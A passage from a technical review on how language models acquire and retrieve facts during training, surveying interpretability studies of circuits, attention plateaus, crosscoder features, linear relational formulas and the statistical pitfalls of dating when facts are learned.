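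They tested whether the change in structure mattered by taking the set of connections from each checkpoint of GPT-2 Small and measuring how well those connections alone could recall the attributes at the other checkpoints. No set improved during formation, but all of them improved during optimisation, and the sets from after the turning point performed 54% better on average than those from before it. Because the connections in each set were fixed, most of its improvement must have come from changes in what its components computed, which comparing lists of connections would not reveal.

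In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) report that models repeatedly gained and lost facts while their loss on the training text kept falling. They trained OLMo and Llama models on 9,171 Wikipedia pages, in versions newer than the models' training data, then asked ten questions about each of 100 people and places. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 100 epochs on the main pages alone, its recall score peaked at 37% to 38% between the third and fifth epochs, then fell to between 20% and 23%.

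Mousavi and colleagues traced circuits in this smaller model over ten epochs of training on the full set of pages, using a single prompt that asked for the name of a country's current head of state. Most of the 50,000 connections in the original circuit dropped out during the first epoch, and the overlap with the original continued to fall. They conclude that training keeps rewriting the circuits for recall, which would explain why the facts don't last.

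The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured overlap with different checkpoints. Ou and colleagues found that circuits grew more similar to the final one, while Mousavi and colleagues found that they grew less similar to the first. A circuit that drifted steadily in no particular direction would produce both results. To tell whether a circuit settles or keeps rewiring, researchers would have to compare neighbouring checkpoints and see whether the changes become smaller.

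Another result in the Llama experiment suggests that training did not destroy the original circuit. When the researchers tested the original set of connections at later epochs, it performed best in the last ones. The connections that had dropped out of the top 50,000 could evidently still do much of the task. With a fixed cut-off, a connection can leave the circuit just because others have become slightly more important.

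The training method also limits what we can conclude from the turnover. To save memory, Mousavi and colleagues updated only two of the matrices in each attention layer. The feed-forward weights never changed, so a circuit map can change greatly while any facts stored in those weights stay where they were.

In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each concept, which is closer to the level of individual facts. They gave real concepts made-up names, so a model might learn facts about dogs as facts about an unfamiliar animal. After a model had learned the new concepts, they trained it on unrelated biographies to make it forget those concepts. In GPT-2 Large, measures such as the density of connections in the circuits rose and levelled off during learning, then rose briefly and declined during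 forgetting.

The model also tended to learn concepts with denser circuits better, with a rank correlation of about 0.45. Randomly constructed circuits showed almost no such relationship. This correlation leaves roughly four-fifths of the variation in rank unexplained, and denser circuits were about as strongly associated with more forgetting. The researchers did not alter the circuits, so the density could be a result of successful learning or of some property that makes a concept easy to learn.

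### Matching features across checkpoints

Heads and layers are large units, and the same head can serve different functions at different times. Researchers can study smaller units by breaking the hidden state down into features, which are directions that each ideally correspond to one recognisable property of the text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of such features, with only a few active for any one token. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, the dictionaries are unrelated, so feature 500 in one has no connection with feature 500 in another.

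A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied it to models from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM series, each with about a billion parameters. They ran the same text through two or three checkpoints of a model and recorded the hidden state $x_c$ from the middle layer of each checkpoint $c$. The crosscoder combines these into a single list of feature activations $f$, then uses that list to reconstruct every checkpoint's hidden state:

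$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\, x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoding and decoding matrices, so the direction that represents a feature can change between checkpoints while the feature keeps its number. The crosscoder's training penalises reconstruction errors and active features, which encourages the crosscoder to use one feature for a property that several checkpoints share. If only one checkpoint represents the property, the other checkpoints' decoding weights for that feature can shrink towards zero.

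A feature may be present without affecting the model's answers. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would fall if they set the feature to zero. They called this its indirect effect, $\mathrm{IE}$, and compared it across checkpoints:

$$\text{relative indirect effect at } c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}$$

The Pythia comparison used checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens and tested subject-verb agreement. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", had 2% of its effect at the first checkpoint, 68% at the second and 30% at the last. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint.

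Early features often responded to particular pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans", while later features often responded to grammatical categories. Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance to over 90% by 4 billion tokens, but many important features were specific to either the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens or the one at 286 billion. The features a model uses for a task can therefore keep changing long after its accuracy has levelled off.

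The relative effect has to be read together with the absolute one, because a feature whose effects are all tiny can still have 99% of its total effect at one checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues therefore focused on the features with the largest effects. They estimated these effects from gradients, so removing a feature may not have the predicted result, although they ran some ablations as a check.

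Applying crosscoders to facts would take more checkpoints and larger dictionaries, as well as new prompts. Two or three checkpoints can show whether a feature appears early or late, but not exactly when. The dictionaries had 16,384 features to cover all of a model's text, so few could be specific to a fact like Canada's capital. A feature for capitals or for Canada would be easier to find, but its appearance wouldn't show that the model had linked the two.

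### When a relation becomes linear

Merullo and colleagues looked for a signature that belongs to factual recall by design. For some relations, a simple formula can approximate everything the model does between processing the subject and producing the object:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state at the subject in a middle layer, and $o$ is the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt, which the model uses to predict the object. The matrix $W$ and vector $b$ are the same for every subject in the relation. To estimate them, the researchers averaged how $o$ responded to small changes in $s$ across eight examples, then scaled the result.

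They tested the formula by using it to edit the model's hidden states. Given "Miles Davis plays the", the model should predict "trumpet". They used the formula to compute a change to the hidden state for Miles Davis that should make the model predict "guitar" instead. The relation's *causality* score is the share of such edits that work. Another test is whether the formula predicts the same word as the model, but this is misleading at early checkpoints, which often predict one word for every subject.

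The team measured 24 relations at eight OLMo checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. Causality correlated strongly (0.82) with how often a relation's subjects and objects had appeared together by each checkpoint. In the 7-billion-parameter model, average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose pairs had appeared together at least about 1,000 times on average. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the threshold was about 4,000. Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had high causality then, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than the total amount of training.

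Causality also had a correlation of 0.74 with recall, measured on prompts that included five worked examples, but the two sometimes differed widely. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the relation's causality was only 44% and the stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The model must have recalled many of these facts in a way that a single linear formula doesn't capture. For the countries that foods come from, causality at one point was 65% while recall was only 42%, so the linear structure had developed faster than recall. Such gaps had mostly closed by the end of training.

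Since $W$ and $b$ are the same for Canada and Kenya, the difference between Ottawa and Nairobi has to come from $s$, which the earlier layers have already computed. The formula therefore doesn't show where the model stores the answers. Merullo and colleagues could also estimate the formula just as well from examples that the model answered wrongly. A good linear formula is therefore a sign that the model consistently reads a relation from its subjects in the same way, and such a formula can exist before the model knows many of the individual answers.

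### One fact, a relation or recall in general?

These signatures differ in what they measure and in how specific they are to a fact.

| Signature | What it measures | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Head and layer roles in OLMo-7B | How widely the model uses a component across 160 sentences | Recall in general or a relation; one fact only for answer-specific heads |
| Algorithm scores in Pythia | How much a task depends on each step of a known circuit | One task, and not factual recall |
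| Circuits for invented biographies | Which connections matter for recalling personal attributes | Recall of a group of facts |
| The head-of-state circuit in Llama | Which connections matter for one prompt across countries | One relation |
| Concept circuits | The structure of the connections used for one invented concept | All the facts about one subject |
| Crosscoder features | How a feature's effect is divided among checkpoints | One property of the text, so far grammatical |
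| Linear formulas in OLMo | Whether one formula can change a relation's answers as predicted | One relation |

Answer-specific heads are the only entry that concerns a single fact, and whether a head gets that label can depend on whether it is on the route to one answer or two. A signature of the fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital would have to change when the model learned that fact and stay the same when it learned "Nairobi". The OLMo test set contains 19 capitals, and researchers could date recall of each one separately. If the route for Canada changed more when the model began to recall Ottawa than when it began to recall the other 18 capitals, the change would at least be tied to that fact.

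## Do the circuits for retrieving facts form before the facts are learned?

Most internal signs of recall are specific to a whole relation, or to recall in general, rather than to a single fact. This may be because many facts share the components that retrieve them, such as an attention head that helps retrieve every country's capital. If these components form before the model has learned most capitals, we can't reliably infer from their appearance when the model stored the fact that Ottawa is Canada's capital.

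### A plateau before the first facts

The clearest evidence on which comes first is from a small model trained from scratch. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer with 8 layers and 44 million parameters only on invented biographies. By default these covered 64,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, subject studied, employer and current city. Each biography had one sentence per attribute, in random order. Every sentence gave the person's full name and the type of attribute before its value, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics".

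The researchers wrote 25 sentence templates for each attribute. For each person, they trained the model on 20 of these and tested it on the other five, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence. They could also calculate a baseline, the average surprisal of a model that had learned nothing about individuals. With 200 equally likely universities, this is $\log_2 200$, or 7.6 bits. An average surprisal below the baseline means the model has learned something about particular people.

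Training went through three phases. First, the model quickly learned which answers were common for each attribute, which brought its loss down to the baseline. The loss then stayed at that level for a long time, with accuracy close to zero. Finally, the model began to link people to their attributes, and accuracy rose gradually.

The plateau in the middle lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, which the researchers varied from 4,000 to 256,000. Each training step used 128 biographies, so with 64,000 people, about 500 steps passed between biographies of the same person. Doubling the population doubles that interval. The same three phases appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models of up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent model without attention.

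### Training with borrowed attention patterns

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the attention needed for recall was developing during the plateau. An attention head's *pattern* is a set of weights that determine how much each token position takes from each earlier one. At position $i$, the head's output is

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, $W$ is a matrix that transforms it, and the pattern weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one. If the position that predicts the answer gives the person's name a weight near zero, almost nothing stored about that person can reach the answer through this head. During training, the error signal that travels back to the name through the head shrinks by the same factor, so it gives the feed-forward layers at the name very little information about how to change.

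To test this idea, the team used a training intervention called *attention patching*:

1. Train a reference model and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Start a new model from the same initial weights.
3. Give the new model and one reference checkpoint the same biographies. In every layer, replace the new model's attention pattern with the one the reference checkpoint produces for that text.
4. Update the new model's remaining weights as usual, leave the reference checkpoint unchanged, and continue to the end of training.

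The new model had no plateau when it used attention patterns from after the reference model's plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau generally worked better than earlier ones, but those from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than an untrained model's. By then the reference model was predicting answers from words such as "degree", and its attention had moved away from names, whereas an untrained model spreads its attention over the whole text, including the name.

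Changing the attention sped up learning, which is much better evidence than co-emergence that attention was holding recall back. The new model hadn't seen any of the people either, so the plateau isn't just the time a model needs to see each person often enough. A larger population probably lengthens the plateau because each name comes up less often, which makes it harder to learn to attend to names.

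One weakness is that the reference model had trained on the same people, so its later patterns might have carried some information about them. A reference model trained on different people would rule this out. But another experiment in the study suggests that the circuits transfer between people. When the researchers started with a subset of the population and added the rest later, the model recalled 94.9% of the attributes of 128,000 people after 16,000 steps. A comparison model trained on only 83,000 people learned nearly all of their attributes, which would be 63% of the attributes of all 128,000.

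Nguyen and colleagues found something similar with random sequences. The better a one-layer model's attention outputs distinguished sequences it had never seen, the better its feed-forward layers could then memorise new ones.

### What later training damages

Retrieval and storage also seemed to be separate when Zucchet and colleagues continued training the model only on biographies of new people. Its recall of the original 64,000 people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones, but its attention patterns on the original biographies hardly changed.

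The researchers then trained a small feed-forward network, with no attention, to link each of 8,192 random inputs to one of 30 answers. The network showed the same sudden loss when they trained it on new pairs. They concluded that new associations corrupt old ones in the feed-forward layers, while the attention that retrieves them stays mostly intact.

This is plausible, but the small network only shows that feed-forward layers can fail in this way. The attention measurements were averages over many heads and texts and didn't cover the matrix $W$, which could have changed while the attention patterns stayed the same. Some recall also survived the collapse, even where the loss had returned to about the no-knowledge baseline.

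The damage depended on whether the model had already learned something about the people. In a separate run, further training on people it had rarely seen caused no such collapse and raised recall of their attributes from about 50% to nearly 70%. This may be because the model gave confident wrong answers about people it had never seen, and had done so since it first learned about individuals. A retrieval circuit that works for any name would also produce an answer for an unseen person. Training on unseen people then has to correct these errors, which requires large changes to weights that are also used to recall facts about the original people.

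### Learning to retrieve a fact in advance

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, tested directly whether a model can learn a way of retrieving facts before it is trained on those facts. They fine-tuned two copies of Pythia-410M on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy's training data contained only statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other's contained the same facts in five forms, including questions and labels such as "Capital of A: B." They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

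| Prompt for a new capital | Trained first on statements only | Trained first on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The first row shows that both copies had learned the new capitals. Only the copy with earlier practice could retrieve them after a colon, although neither had seen these exact prompts. This practice helped even when it used wrong capitals (64% on the third prompt) or currencies instead of capitals (90%), so the model must have learned something about the form of the request that it could reuse for other facts. Prompts that shared no pair of consecutive tokens with the practised forms improved little, as the last row shows.

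Jang and colleagues gave the failing copy the third prompt but replaced the hidden state just before the answer with one from a successful prompt. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. Using a state from a prompt about a different country raised it to 95.1%, so the replacement can't have supplied the capital. Much of the effect in the layer they tested came from ending the prompt with "is" instead of a colon.

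These models had already finished pretraining, and the new facts came in very uniform sentences, so learning from ordinary text may be different. Still, a researcher who used the third prompt to date when the models learned these facts would have concluded that one copy never learned them. That copy still scored zero after four times as much training on the new capitals.

### What an acquisition date may be dating

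Suppose a model develops a circuit for retrieving capitals after 50 billion tokens of training. If it stores the answer for Canada at 80 billion tokens, the circuit forms well before the model can recall the fact. But the weights might already hold enough information about Ottawa at 30 billion tokens, with no way to use it until the circuit forms. Recall would then begin at 50 billion tokens, and the measured acquisition date would be 20 billion tokens later than storage. A researcher who looked only at attention would find the same circuit forming at the same time in both cases.

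Recording when a model first recalls each of many facts could help show whether recall is delayed by a missing retrieval circuit or by the time it takes to store the facts. If the circuit is missing, the model should start recalling facts at about the same time once it forms, even if some appeared in training far more often than others. If storage is the limit, the model should generally recall the more frequent facts first.

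The biography experiments suggest that a model has difficulty storing facts before it forms the circuit for retrieving them. Zucchet and colleagues even suggest that models don't retain data from before the end of the plateau. But Jang and colleagues' results show that a model can store a fact through one kind of prompt and still be unable to retrieve it through another.

### A theory in which each depends on the other

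Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, worked out how attention and stored associations develop in a simplified one-layer model. The model scores each possible answer $o$ by adding up contributions from the tokens $s$ in the prompt:

$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_s z_s\, y_{o,s}$$

Here $y_{o,s}$ is the strength of the stored association between the token and the answer, and $z_s$ is the attention the token receives. Let $\varepsilon_o$ be the prediction error, which is one minus the predicted probability for the right answer and minus the predicted probability for any other. For a token that appears once in the prompt, training changes the two quantities at the rates

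$$\dot y_{o,s} = \eta_Y\, z_s\, \varepsilon_o, \qquad \dot z_s = \eta_Z \sum_o y_{o,s}\, \varepsilon_o$$

where $\eta_Y$ and $\eta_Z$ are their learning rates. An association can't grow while its token receives no attention, and attention to a token can't grow until the token has some association. These equations also imply that

$$\frac{z_s^2}{\eta_Z} - \sum_o \frac{y_{o,s}^2}{\eta_Y}$$

stays constant throughout training. Attention to a token and its associations therefore have to strengthen together. In this model co-emergence is a mathematical necessity, even though only the associations distinguish one answer from another.

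The learning rates determine whether associations or attention change faster. Wang and colleagues assume that associations change much faster, which seems to reverse the order in the biography experiments. But they assume this to keep the mathematics manageable, so it isn't evidence about the order in real models. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) studies how the order of learning also depends on the algorithm that updates the weights. It builds on earlier theory in which a simplified model learns about relations before subjects.

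Wang and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the plateau. The words in sentence templates are far more common than any one name, so the model learns their associations first and relies on them until it has learned those of the names. When they trained Pythia-160M on biographies of 100,000 people, its answers to any one template were unusually alike during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues' explanation also predicts this. The plateau disappeared in the attention patching experiment even though names were just as rare, so rarity probably causes the delay mainly by slowing the development of attention.

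According to the theory, training only on new facts replaces the old associations but preserves the attention patterns. In Pythia-160M, accuracy on the first token of the original answers fell from about 95% to 9% as the model learned about 20,000 new people. This drop confirms that the model forgets the original facts, but it doesn't establish why.

One of the study's controls suggests that the lost facts had something in common. With no old biographies in the new training data, Qwen2.5-0.5B was only 25% accurate on the original people. When old biographies of half of them made up a tenth of the data, accuracy on all the original people was 83%. Even if the model answered perfectly about that half, it must have scored at least 66% on the others, whose biographies were not in the new data. The old biographies may have preserved a retrieval circuit that the model used for both halves. Or they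 may just have kept the weights from moving far enough to overwrite the other half's associations.

### Does the same order hold in natural pretraining?

Zucchet and colleagues speculate that plateaus also occur in training on natural text when a missing circuit is the main obstacle to a task. There are reasons to expect shorter delays there. In their experiments, the plateau was shortest when some people appeared much more often than others, though extreme imbalance made it longer again. Natural text is also very uneven, so a model could develop retrieval circuits from well-known people and places and then use them for obscure ones. Many other tasks, such as working out who "she" refers to, also train the model to attend to names.

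However, facts of any one kind make up a tiny share of natural text. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into other training data. As the biographies' share of the data fell, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially with the inverse of that share. We therefore can't estimate how long a plateau would last in Pythia or OLMo by scaling up the plateau in the biography model.

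The OLMo injection study provides indirect evidence that retrieval circuits exist fairly early. At 170 billion tokens, the first exposure to an invented fact raised the probability of the answer more than later exposures did. A model that still had to learn to attend to the subjects of such sentences would probably have responded more slowly. Merullo and colleagues' linear formulas also sometimes developed before recall, as with the countries that foods come from. Recall developed first for stars and their constellations, so the order may differ between relations.

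*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets results such as Ou and colleagues' as suggesting that models learn how to retrieve knowledge before they learn the knowledge itself. But those results come from continued pretraining, in models that already had circuits for other facts.

If retrieval circuits form early and are then reused for many facts, the model will learn most facts with little visible change in attention. A stable circuit between two checkpoints would then not be evidence that the model had stopped storing new facts.

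### Information that the output layer can't yet express

A model also needs a working output layer to express what its hidden states contain. This layer, called the unembedding, has a list of numbers $w_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The token's score is $h \cdot w_v$, where $h$ is the final hidden state. If $h'$ and $w'_v$ are the values at a later checkpoint, the change in the score has two parts, one from the hidden state and one from the output layer:

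$$h' \cdot w'_v - h \cdot w_v = (h' - h) \cdot w_v + h' \cdot (w'_v - w_v)$$

A better answer can therefore come from a better hidden state, a better output layer or both.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Pythia's output layer reorganises most between steps 512 and 1,600, or about 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens. During this period, the layer's entries for related words, such as the names of animals, become easier to tell apart from the rest of the vocabulary. Small Pythia models also stop answering at random during this period, so some of that improvement may come from the output layer.

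The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads the hidden state directly, to find information that didn't yet show in the model's output. By step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, the probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance.

An immature output layer can't be the only reason for this gap, because none of the output layers from later intermediate checkpoints did better on those hidden states. In Pythia-1B, the final output layer did raise accuracy on the step-1,000 hidden states from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% when the researchers rotated that layer to match the early one as closely as possible. The evidence for an immature output layer is stronger in ordinary text prediction, where output layers from somewhat later checkpoints worked better on early hidden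 states even after this rotation.

He and colleagues also trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the output layer learned. With a faster output layer, the gap between the probe and the model's own predictions closed sooner, while the final loss was nearly the same. This is causal evidence that the output layer affects when a model can express information, though the models were very small and each setting was run only once.

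None of the study's main tasks involved recalling facts. The prompt already shows that "keys" is plural, so the hidden state only has to preserve that information, whereas the fact that Canada's capital is Ottawa has to come from the weights. A probe for capitals would also be hard to test, because each capital usually belongs to only one country, so a probe trained on some countries couldn't name the capitals of others. The study therefore doesn't show that models hold facts before they can express them.

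Pythia's reorganisation also has limited relevance to facts because it ends after about 3 billion tokens, and most facts probably become available later. In OLMo 2 7B, the largest changes came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or roughly 38 to 117 billion tokens. This overlaps with when the earlier OLMo-7B learned many common facts. However, the OLMo 2 peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance, and the model's output layer developed more gradually.

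### When two computations compete

Recall can also improve because something that was producing a wrong answer no longer determines the output. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied this in *Copying Before Suppression*, using the John and Mary task, where the right answer is the name mentioned only once. They compared only the scores of the two names, so a model that guesses is right half the time.

Pythia-160M fell well below that, preferring the correct name in only 31.7% of prompts at step 2,000, although its loss on ordinary text was still falling. It later recovered and ended near 100%. The same dip appeared in nine other training runs of this size and in the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter models.

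The model preferred the repeated name, "John", because some attention heads learned to copy it to the end of the prompt before another head learned to lower its score. When the researchers replaced the copying heads' outputs with their average outputs on prompts without a repeated name, the preference for "John" weakened. The head that lowers the repeated name's score in the finished 160-million-parameter model gave the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000.

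Dahiya and Blondin then copied the suppressing head's final weights into the early checkpoint and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy in the 160-million-parameter model rose from 31.7% to 68.7%. Across the three model sizes, the swap closed 35% to 68% of the gap between the early and final models in the two names' relative scores. The head is therefore an important part of the recovery, but other changes must contribute too.

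Related reversals occurred in GPT-2 and OLMo, though the researchers didn't establish that the same mechanism caused them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar order in OLMo 2 1B on a different task. The model could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested, after 21 billion tokens. Later, between 315 and 839 billion tokens, it learned to withhold a label when none had been repeated.

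All these tasks depend on information in the prompt, but factual recall could involve the same kind of competition. A model might raise the score of "Toronto" because the city often appears near "Canada", and later develop a component that lowers it. "Ottawa" would then become the top answer even if nothing stored about Ottawa had changed. Judged by top-1 accuracy, the model would seem to acquire the fact when the suppressing component appeared. Researchers could detect this by recording both cities' scores before the model converts them to probabilities, and checking whether Ottawa's rose or Toronto's fell.

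## Could recall and an internal signature rise together without being connected?

Several studies found that recall and an internal signature developed over the same stretch of training. In OLMo-7B, many feed-forward layers changed roles at about the time the model's accuracy passed 80%. The two can coincide even if the signature has nothing to do with how the model came to recall the facts. Many measurements rise as a model trains, so unrelated ones often rise together. Researchers also calculate some signatures from the model's answers, and these signatures rise when recall improves even if the mechanism stays the same.

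### Most measurements rise during training

Suppose a researcher tests six checkpoints of a model and measures recall as the average probability the model assigns to the right answer for a set of capital cities. The researcher also measures two internal signatures. Signature A comes from the mechanism that retrieves the capitals, and signature B comes from an unrelated part of the model that handles punctuation.

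| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Signature A | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Measure B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Recall has a correlation of about 1.00 with A and 0.92 with B. A researcher who had measured only B could easily mistake B for part of the mechanism. Each checkpoint continues training from the one before it, so a correlation of 0.92 across six checkpoints is weaker evidence than it would be across six independent experiments.

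The changes between neighbouring checkpoints distinguish A from B. Recall grew by 0.03, 0.15, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05. A grew most when recall did, and its changes have a correlation of 0.99 with those in recall. B grew most, by 0.25, before recall had started to climb. Its changes have a correlation of about −0.35 with those in recall, which is indistinguishable from zero with only five changes. Subtracting a straight-line trend from each series gives almost the same correlations, 0.99 and −0.38.

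Even 0.99 is weaker evidence if the researcher found A by searching. If the changes in all 1,024 of OLMo-7B's attention heads were random and unrelated to recall, there would still be a roughly 40% chance that at least one matched recall this closely over five changes.

Real training runs produce correlations as high as the invented ones. *TopoGeoScore* (2026) reports correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 between geometric measures of a model and its accuracy within one run, and attributes them mainly to both changing as training goes on. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, checked whether their result was more than a shared trend. They fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, in 90 runs, and measured how differently individual training examples acted on the weights. This measure rose with the gap between training and validation accuracy in every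 run, and the association remained positive in 89 runs after they removed a linear trend. The association also appeared in the changes from one epoch to the next.

Comparing changes works less well when many parts of a model develop in the same short period. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that several attention heads can specialise within one window of training. They therefore treat the components that changed during a window only as candidates for the mechanism behind a new ability.

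### A shared trend in Pythia

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests for shared trends across all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B and all 144 of its components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers). The task was to predict the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, so it didn't involve factual recall.

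They measured each component's ablation effect and its Fisher trace. The ablation effect is how far the model's predictions move when the component's output is removed. The Fisher trace is how far the predictions move on average when the component's weights change slightly at random. The two should be related, because if the predictions depend more on a component, they should also be more sensitive to changes in its weights.

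| What the researchers correlated with a component's Fisher trace | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Its own ablation effect | 0.59 |
| The same, after controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step | 0.15 |
| Changes in its own ablation effect between neighbouring checkpoints, with the same controls | 0.51 |
| Changes in the median ablation effect of all components | 0.50 |
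| Changes in the ablation effect of a random other component | 0.26 |

Most of the association between a component's Fisher trace and its ablation effect is a trend across the whole model, which neither the controls nor the comparison of changes removed. The association is fairly strong in the third row, but it is almost as strong in the fourth, where a typical component's ablation effect replaces the component's own. Some of the association is specific to individual components, since 82% of them had a Fisher trace that matched their own ablation effect better than it matched the substitutes.

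Ji and colleagues also combined weights from different checkpoints to find out why a component's Fisher trace changed. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change, later parts of the network for 44%, and earlier parts for 35%. A signature measured at one component can therefore change mainly because other parts of the network changed.

Another of their measures, the gain Fisher, did much better. It measures how strongly the predictions respond when the component's output is scaled slightly up or down. Its changes correlated at 0.97 with changes in the component's own ablation effect but only 0.12 with changes in the median effect, so a shared trend can't explain the match. However, ablation scales the same output all the way to zero, so the two measurements would be expected to agree.

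### When better recall raises the score

Causal tracing is more directly linked to recall, because if the model assigns the answer little probability to begin with, restoring a state can recover only a little.

Imagine a mechanism that always recovers 60% of the probability lost to the noise.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the clean run | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Probability in the corrupted run | 0.01 | 0.05 |
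| Gap | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Share recovered | 60% | 60% |
| Indirect effect | 0.012 | 0.45 |

The indirect effect grows almost fortyfold even though the mechanism hasn't changed. A plot of all layers and checkpoints would seem to show a peak emerging in the middle feed-forward layers just as the model learned the facts.

Dividing by the gap removes this problem in the example. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, did this to compare ordinary language models with ones that fill in masked words in several steps, because noise lowered the answer's probability by very different amounts in different models. For each fact, they calculated

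$$100 \times \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

and then averaged over facts. Both checkpoints in the table would score 60.

The normalised score becomes unreliable when the gap between the clean and corrupted probabilities is close to zero, as it is for most facts at early checkpoints. An error of 0.002 in the restored probability shifts the early score by 10 percentage points but the late score by only 0.3. If the clean probability is 0.011 and the corrupted one 0.010, the same error shifts the score by 200 points. If random variation puts the corrupted probability above the clean one, the score changes sign.

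Scores for whole circuits have related problems. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) examines a common score, the percentage of a model's preference for the right answer that a circuit recovers. This score can be negative or exceed 100%, and it depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that a normalised score of this type is unstable on MMLU and other general datasets, and proposes a replacement.

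Averaging makes the problem worse, because a few facts with tiny gaps can outweigh all the others. Suppose nine facts have gaps of 0.5, and restoring the state recovers 60% of each gap. A tenth fact has a gap of 0.001, and restoring the state happens to lower its probability by 0.01. Its recovery is −1,000%, which lowers the average to −46%. Dividing the total of the indirect effects by the total of the gaps gives about 60%. But this method gives more weight to facts with larger gaps, so the figure for early in training will mostly describe the few facts that the model already recalls.

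Whether the mechanism appears to have changed can also depend on the scale. In log probability, the invented mechanism recovers 72% of what the noise removed at the early checkpoint and 83% at the late one, so the same three probabilities would suggest that it had become stronger. A researcher should therefore check that any trend appears on both scales.

Park and Jo also compared their models using only facts to which both gave similar probabilities in the clean run. The peak was still weaker in the models that fill in masked words, so lower confidence in the answers couldn't explain the difference. A researcher could make the same comparison between checkpoints by tracing facts with a clean probability between 0.4 and 0.6 at 50 billion tokens, then facts in that range at 500 billion. The two sets would mostly contain different facts, though. Facts in the range at the earlier checkpoint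 would tend to be more common in the training text, and the model might process common subjects differently.

### Ablation when the model is guessing

Ablation scores also depend on how well the model performs, as Li and Subramani found when they applied their circuit tests to ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. Removing any part of a network can do damage, so they compared each circuit with a random set of components from outside it. The control set had the same number of attention heads and feed-forward layers as the circuit. Their score is

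$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the control set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

For most of pretraining, this score was hard to interpret. The model was close to chance on addition, on science questions and on questions about the colours of objects in a short passage, so an ablation could not lower its accuracy much. Accuracy on addition was about 2% before the final stage of training, so removing a circuit essential to all of the model's ability to add could lower it by only about two percentage points. Dividing by such a low accuracy makes the score larger but no more certain.

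Accuracy rose sharply in the final stage, when the model trained on more carefully chosen data. It went from 2% to 37% on addition, from 27% to 60% on the easier science questions and from 38% to 98% on the colour questions. Ablation could then lower accuracy by much more, so a jump in necessity at this point wouldn't show that the circuit had just formed.

Multiple-choice questions can also make a circuit appear necessary for scientific knowledge that the model never had. Li and Subramani counted an answer as correct only if the right token was the most probable in the whole vocabulary. A model that guesses among four letters scores about 25% under this rule, but ablating the circuit can reduce the score to zero if it stops the model from answering with a letter.

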